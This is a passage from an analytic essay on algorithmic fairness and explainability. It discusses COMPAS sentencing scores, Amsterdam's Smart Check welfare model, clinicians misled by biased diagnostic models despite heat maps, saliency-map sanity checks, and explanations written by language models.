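Because the COMPAS method was secret, the court was also unsure how the score used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The judges allowed the use of sex either way, because it appeared to make the scores more accurate. ProPublica found that in Broward County, which didn't use Northpointe's version for women, 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with a high score. A high score therefore overstated the risk for women. This supports the court's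 point about accuracy, but it doesn't resolve the objection that people should not be punished for the statistics of their sex.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report containing a score must also warn them that:

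- the developer has kept the weights secret;
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin;
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but no way to correct it. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders can't tell whether an 8 should be a 6. The limits are also hard to enforce. Loomis's report carried a warning that COMPAS scores were not meant for deciding on imprisonment, yet the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. A judge may sincerely believe that and be wrong, since few people can tell how much a number influenced them.

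The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The Wisconsin ruling came before the European judgment on CK's phone contract and gives a person far less to use in contesting a decision.

Keeping COMPAS secret may not have made it more accurate. In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported in *Science Advances* that a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Equivant objected that they had misdescribed its risk model and had not tested their own on an independent set of people. But Rudin and colleagues cite several other studies, on different datasets, in which readable models matched opaque ones at predicting reoffending. Some of these models are short enough for a judge to memorise. A state that adopted one could debate the conflict between error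 rates in public, but it would still face that conflict, because a model based on age and previous offences was about as unequal as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

### Whether explanations help people judge fairness

A gap in error rates is a measure of fairness that an auditor calculates from outcomes. Many experiments instead study perceived fairness by asking people how fair a system seems to them, and their answers can differ from the auditor's result.

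Dodge, Liao and colleagues compared four styles of explanation in an experiment with more than 160 online workers, described in *Explaining models* (2019). Participants considered some styles inherently less fair, while others made them more confident that the algorithm was fair. Their existing opinions about algorithms also affected how they reacted. A company could therefore make its model seem fairer by changing only the style of its explanations.

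The experiment also found that some styles of explanation were better at exposing problems that affected the whole model, while others were better at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case, as the Finnish borrower's counterfactual did. An auditor who wants people to look for unfairness should probably give them more than one style.

People can notice that a model is unfair without knowing which of its outputs to reject. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to identify people's occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI. The explanations showed which features of the text the AI relied on. They changed how fair participants thought the AI was, and those perceptions were related to how often participants followed its recommendations.

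When the explanations highlighted gender, participants suspected bias and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than when the explanations highlighted words relevant to the job. Those overrides were no more accurate, Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. The suspicion was reasonable, but a model that relies on gender can still be right about most people, and the highlighting doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

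More worryingly, Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations that seemed relevant to the task led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced errors matching a stereotype. For example, if the AI labels a female professor as a schoolteacher and highlights "students" and "classes", a participant may accept the label because both words are obviously related to teaching, without wondering whether the AI would have given it to a man. The participant would then rate the AI as fair even though it had misclassified the professor.

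A judge could make the same mistake with a risk score. An explanation that mentioned only a defendant's age would look relevant and contain nothing about race. It would also completely and faithfully describe the age rule that Rudin and colleagues tested, which wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

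## Amsterdam's explainable welfare-fraud model

Northpointe kept the COMPAS calculation secret, and outsiders measured its errors only after courts had started using it. The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid both problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias before using it on live applications, and gave journalists code and documents when they asked. It still stopped the project after a pilot in which the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others and did no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

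Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with MIT Technology Review and a Dutch newspaper, and they published their findings in June 2025. The fullest account is the MIT Technology Review article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### Why the city wanted a readable model

Dutch authorities had a bad record with fraud-detection algorithms. The national government had used one to check childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

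The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. Investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find a real problem more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

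Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, in the same family as the readable pneumonia model, and added up a separate contribution from each input. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's total assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists income and housing situation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

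According to the register entry, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to refuse it. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

### Fifteen people who wanted it stopped

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. It also consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whose scientific director, Sennay Ghebreab, warns that a model trained on past investigations can learn the investigators' biases.

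The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, was much less willing. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its objections, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should end. The council thought it disproportionate to screen everyone with an algorithm when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

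Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), whose title is the model's Dutch name, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design. This is accurate but incomplete, because the council's main advice was to stop, and the city did not follow it.

### Measuring wrongful flags

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones to see which flags were wrong. These checks had no consequences for the applicants.

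To compare groups, the city had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports published the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model, which work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 40% | 33% |
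| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 14% | 18% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. The other two measures show the opposite. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations, which can do harm, evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

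The choice is reasonable, and it has a practical advantage, since an auditor has to check only the flagged applications. But it can hide a difference among people who have done nothing wrong. In these figures, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 people in each group, it would have met the city's standard exactly. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. (All of these figures depend on staff judging correctly which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.)

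The first version failed by the city's own measure. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

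### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias against migrants, the developers used reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western group and 60 of the non-Western group. The developers could count each Western problem case as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, which gives both groups 50. They would adjust the cases without problems in the opposite direction:

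| | Problem found | No problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted records, nationality no longer predicts whether an application has a problem, so an input that was useful mainly as a proxy for nationality loses much of its influence. The numbers in this example are invented, but the city shifted its weights in the same directions. To do so, it had to know the nationality of the people in its training data, even though the model never used nationality as an input.

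On the test data, the correction almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

The city did not try to correct the bias against men, and it persisted. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened. Lighthouse Reports calls this trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis, as a spokesperson later confirmed, did not cover whether applicants had children.

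Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected that reweighting could make the model fair to migrants on average while leaving it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. An auditor can test these subgroups, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people to test, so the results soon become too uncertain to use.

### Nearly 1,600 live applications

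In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the register entry gives April to July.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers'.

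It's unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. The article that the Pulitzer Center republished describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the only benchmark was how caseworkers had done earlier, with different applicants.

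The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training records were cases that deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of new applicants really needed investigating, correcting a score for this difference means multiplying its odds by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. A score of 0.56 has odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27, which become 0.096, so an application just above the cutoff would have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cutoff was too low and thinks the city could easily have raised it.

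Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% gap between the sexes would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 300 people, or nearly one applicant in five. That would be high even for a model that flagged too many people. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, because weights that balance one set of applicants may not balance the next.

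The pilot could not show that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed such bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

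### What outsiders could inspect

Because the city shared several versions of the model, the journalists could invent a welfare applicant and see how Smart Check would score her. The Participation Council could argue about particular inputs and get some removed. If someone had asked why the number of addresses counted, the city could have shown how much that input contributed to the score, then defended the input or removed it. Defendants scored by COMPAS had no comparable way to examine or challenge the model.

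But the council needed only a list of the model's inputs to make its argument, and the city could have published that list for an opaque model too. The audit didn't require a readable model either, because the city found the bias by counting errors in each group, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

Unlike ProPublica, Lighthouse Reports had the formula, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received only totals for eight demographic groupings. This arrangement could let outsiders audit many public systems without seeing anyone's file, though they have to trust the organisation that runs the tests. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

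Publishing a description of the model did not keep the public correctly informed either. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that it judges applications better than staff do, which the pilot had contradicted almost two years earlier. The entry also still states that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, a claim on which the pilot had cast serious doubt.

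### Whether the safeguards worked

On one reading, the project ended as it should have, because the city tested the model, limited it to a pilot, found that it wasn't good enough, and stopped before it could affect more people. The city estimated that this cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Rotterdam, by comparison, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

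This reading is right about the pilot, but the earlier safeguards all failed to stop the model. The readable design, the expert reviews and the bias test on past applications gave the city confidence in a model that then failed on new applications. Some of the people it wrongly flagged in the pilot may have been investigated as a result.

Stopping Smart Check also left the caseworkers in charge, despite the bias the city had measured in their decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, considers stopping it "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

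The recipients' representatives object to more than the model's error rates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the risk of a discriminatory computer system was one reason the council opposed the pilot. She agrees that caseworkers also discriminate. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of the people they serve. Even a perfectly fair model for choosing whom to investigate would not have helped with these problems.

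Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which draws on more than ten years of research, concludes that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations, particularly in law enforcement, social security and migration. Many of the systems behind the Dutch scandals were crude or untested, so their failures don't prove that a careful system must fail. Smart Check was careful, so it is stronger evidence for Amnesty's position. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check left gender out, but the pilot still found a gap between women and men.

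De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model would make mistakes too, and might miss some groups more than others. But a person it flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

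## Clinicians shown heat maps from a biased model

Amsterdam planned to train its staff not to trust Smart Check too much, because someone had to notice when a flag was wrong. A doctor using a diagnostic model also has to notice when it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether such review protects patients from a biased model, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

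### Nine patients with respiratory failure

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs can no longer supply the body with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Common causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. Each needs different treatment, and doctors often find it hard to tell which one a patient has.

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they each completed nine vignettes online. Each vignette described one patient's symptoms, physical examination and laboratory results and included a chest X-ray. Participants judged separately whether the patient had each of the three diseases.

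The clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, to measure how accurate they were by themselves. The next six included a model's estimate of how likely each disease was. The estimates came from a standard model in three of these vignettes and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. The last vignette included advice from an imaginary colleague.

The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases that the researchers built into models. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third always rated COPD as highly likely when the X-ray had passed through a certain image filter. Each participant saw only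 one of these biases, and the model's estimates for the other two diseases were standard.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with every AI estimate and 231 to see the estimate alone. They measured accuracy as the share of all assessments that were correct. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports a baseline of 73% and the changes from it:

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
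|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73% |
| Standard model, estimate alone | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model, estimate alone | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | about 64% |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. The researchers had expected heat maps to restore part of the lost accuracy, but the maps produced no significant improvement. The 2.2-point difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Even with roughly 2,000 independent assessments in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in seven. The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit.

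Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. One would expect this from models that diagnosed disease too often.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faults to be obvious, with heat maps that focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. To create the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted the bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

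The study was an online survey, whereas a doctor on a hospital ward can order another test but may also have less time to look at a heat map. The participants were clinicians who treat patients, and they were younger than average for their professions, so specialists with more experience of such images might have done better. The biased model also supplied half of the AI estimates, which is probably a larger share than a hospital would encounter.

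A rarer bias could be harder to notice, though. Suppose a model is biased for the oldest tenth of patients and standard for the rest. By the study's figures for clinicians shown heat maps, average accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1). A hospital that tracked only the average would record an improvement, even though its oldest patients were diagnosed less accurately than before.

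### What a heat map calculates

Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, works on convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with many small filters. The network's last scanning layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the X-ray.

Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, averaged over the grid's cells:

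αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here S is the score for the diagnosis, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of grid k in the cell at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The heat in each cell is then a weighted sum over all the grids, with negative totals set to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Software enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top as colours.

The sum shows how much a region contributed to the model's output but not which features in it contributed, which is the information a clinician would most like to have. A patch of lung might contain both a haze typical of pneumonia and a drainage tube, each with a strength of 4. One model gives the haze a weight of 0.5 and ignores the tube, while another does the reverse. Both heat maps show a value of 2 for that patch, in the same colour, even though the first model has found a sign of disease and the second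 has only learned that patients with tubes tend to be ill.

The heat map also leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, because the formula sets negative totals to zero. A region that strongly lowered the pneumonia score looks the same as one that had no effect.

A heat map needs interpretation even when the colours are clearly in the wrong place. A clinician who saw coloured bones had to work out that the model was estimating age from them, and that age was raising its pneumonia estimate. She might instead have thought the model had found something in the bones that she had missed. The image filter is even harder to recognise from a heat map, because it alters the whole image rather than one location.

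### Heat maps from a network with random weights

All this assumes that a heat map depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, four years before Adebayo's experiments with planted hospital tags. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back in 17 steps. By the end, nothing the network had learned about objects remained, so a heat map that explains what the network learned should have changed beyond recognition.

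The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. Plain Grad-CAM and the gradient method, which colours each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the score, passed the test.

Other methods gave mixed results that could mislead a viewer. They multiply the gradient by the image, or do something similar, so the outline of the photographed object remains visible even when the gradient is random. In one example, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the bird and which counted against it.

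Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produces strikingly similar pictures. If a model trained on hospital scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have been explaining the diagnoses.

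*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the 2018 test depends on the images used. In a photograph of a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object's outline. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Failing the 2018 test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task, and passing it doesn't prove that the method's maps are accurate. A map can depend on the weights and still describe them badly, and nobody has a set of correct heat maps to compare with.

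The closest substitute is to ask people to mark the disease. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, a trade report, describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which the heat maps overlapped with the diseased area 24% less than a human benchmark did. Grad-CAM did worst on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, and better when the model was confident. When the overlap is poor, the heat map may be wrong about which part of the image the model used, or the model may have used the wrong part. A clinician who sees colours beside a small tumour can't tell which has happened.

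### Testing the model instead

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide the trust and transparency people want in decisions about individual patients. They want developers to validate models rigorously, both on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data and on patients from elsewhere. They also warn against requiring explanations as a condition for using AI in clinics.

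The pneumonia bias in the Michigan study illustrates their case. A developer who tested that model separately on patients aged 80 or over would have found that it rated pneumonia as highly likely in all of them. That check requires a table of results, but no skill in reading heat maps. Jabbour also recommends careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them.

The philosopher Alex John London defends a similar position by comparing AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. What justified prescribing them was evidence that they helped. Plausible explanations have also led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that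 the theory was false. London argues that a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simple models, without evidence of some offsetting benefit, is a "lethal prejudice". (The charge applies only where the simple model really is less accurate, which Rudin disputes for tables of data.)

Explanations can also make people reject a good model. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that clinicians find it hard not to read an explanation as a list of causes. They may then trust a model because its explanation fits their beliefs, or dismiss it because the explanation seems medically absurd. London mentions a model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. The negative result makes no sense as a cause, but it could be a sound predictor if doctors order the test mainly for patients who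 worry them.

The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most AI models meet. Before approving a drug, regulators want trials in which some patients receive it and others don't. A model that has only matched past outcomes has passed a much weaker test, which the asthma rule would also have passed. *In humble defence* therefore calls for impact studies, which measure whether a model improves the decisions that clinicians and patients make together.

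### When hospitals change

A validated model can still fail when its surroundings change. Hospitals replace their scanners, admit different patients and adopt new procedures, whereas a drug remains the same molecule and human biology changes slowly. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large collection of patient records. Inspecting the model revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong sign of imminent death.

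That works as long as hospitals mostly call priests for the dying. If a hospital began offering priest visits to everyone, the model would raise false alarms, and if visits became rarer, it could miss patients in danger. Tests on the old records would not reveal this problem, but anyone who saw priest visits on a list of the model's important inputs could predict it. The same article describes how DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other explanation methods to investigate models that identified COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

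Hospitals should keep testing a model after they install it, just as regulators keep watching for side effects after they approve a drug, but this testing finds a fault only after it has affected patients. If a model's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for roughly 110 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Among those patients, the model would have made about 11 more errors than it would have at its original accuracy.

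This reply is a good argument for explaining models to the people who build and monitor them, but a weaker one for showing a heat map to a doctor in the middle of a shift. The people who build and monitor models have time to examine the inputs, and they can test a suspicion, for example by trying the model at a hospital where priests visit every patient.

Validation may show that a model is right about 90% of patients, but a doctor treating one patient wants to know whether he is among the other 10%. She may also know things the model doesn't. If she sees that a pneumonia estimate rests on a shadow in the left lung, and she knows the shadow is a scar from an old operation, she can discount the estimate. A heat map could help her here because she needs to know which part of the image the estimate rests on.

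The clinician also has to give the patient reasons. London's examples suggest that she doesn't need to explain how a treatment works, since a doctor can honestly tell a patient that trials have shown lithium to help even if nobody knows why. But she does know that she chose lithium for this patient because he has bipolar disorder and has responded badly to another treatment. When an opaque model supplies the diagnosis, she lacks that reason.

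Both points show that clinicians have a use for explanations. The participants in the Michigan study had the same use for them, but the heat maps didn't protect their patients. For now, a hospital would do more for patients assessed by a biased model by testing the model on each group than by adding heat maps to its output. It can only test the groups that somebody thinks of, though, and the image filter is not an obvious candidate like age or weight.

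### What other clinical studies have found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations improved performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six (including Jabbour's) and worsened performance in two. These counts can't show how much a particular kind of explanation helps, because they give small and large studies the same weight and the reviewers included anything that a study's researchers intended as an explanation.

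Studies of wrong advice also had conflicting results. In three, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained a wrong answer, which is the desired effect. Expertise may account for some of the difference. In one study, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help less experienced clinicians, perhaps because only the experts knew enough to check them. Jackson and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to raise trust in general and aim for appropriate reliance.

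Even when the AI is good, a heat map may add little to its answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant. In the Michigan study, most of the gain from the standard model also came from its estimate rather than the heat map.

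Other results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes an experiment in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. In 11 of the studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or clinicians were short of time, both of which are common in emergency departments.

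Clinicians want explanations. In a survey of acute-care staff for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. A hospital that chose its software based on these answers might well buy the heat maps, and its staff might trust the model more without getting better at catching its mistakes.

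Clinicians could learn about a model's bias from experience, even if a heat map doesn't reveal it to them. A doctor who used the biased pneumonia model for a year might notice that it rated pneumonia as likely in every patient over 80, if she learned the final diagnoses. Nine vignettes don't give clinicians that chance. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings and only one followed clinicians over time. None gave clinicians feedback on how well they had used the AI.

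## Explanations written by language models

Clinicians have to work out for themselves what the colours in a heat map mean. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more, can explain its answers in sentences that anyone can read. But it can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and it can sound certain or doubtful on request.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a physics question about a moving cart that hits and sticks to a stationary one. The model correctly answered that the carts have the same velocity after the collision. When the prompt asked for a confident explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that carts stuck together share a final velocity. It expressed doubt only because another prompt asked for an unsure explanation, and the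 reason it gave was that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

### Explanations written to persuade

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested whether explanations written by language models help people decide (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026). Each of the 320 online participants judged 20 cases. Half of the participants predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, using the same 1994 census data as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. The other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course.

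For each case, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model whose predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o stated its prediction before writing the reasons, so every explanation supported the prediction, even when it was wrong. Participants then made their choice, rated their confidence in it, and learned whether they were right.

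Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. But participants who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The persuasive style may have had a similar effect (p < 0.09). The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because participants found its exaggerated language unconvincing.

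Further analysis showed that following the AI more often did not help because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so its results need confirmation.

The accuracy result is also compatible with a small benefit. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 1.5, so their accuracy rises by 2 points. Accuracy would stay the same only if reliance on wrong predictions rose about 2.3 times (70/30) as much as reliance on right ones. With 80 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of roughly 4 or 5 points,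 so it could have missed a small gain from blind agreement. Such a gain would not mean that anyone had become better at spotting errors.

The extremely persuasive explanations also made participants much slower to choose than the other groups, even though the timer started only when the whole explanation was on the screen and they had already had a chance to read it. Response times varied widely, and this result was also exploratory. In a control room or an emergency department, a delay that doesn't improve accuracy is a disadvantage.

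GPT-4o is no longer a current model. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models but did not test those explanations on people. They don't expect the results to be very different, because the newer models' texts and predictions were similar to GPT-4o's.

Language models can also turn other kinds of explanation into prose. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which a model wrote short stories based on Shapley values. People found the stories more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases and understood the AI's reasoning much better, but the stories did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the AI's. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones.

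### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers and colleagues studied whether people can tell from a language model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Researchers can read off the probability assigned to the model's answer, which they call its confidence, but users normally see only the text.

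In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence.

The table gives the AUC, here a measure of how well each set of confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is guessing):

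| Model | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

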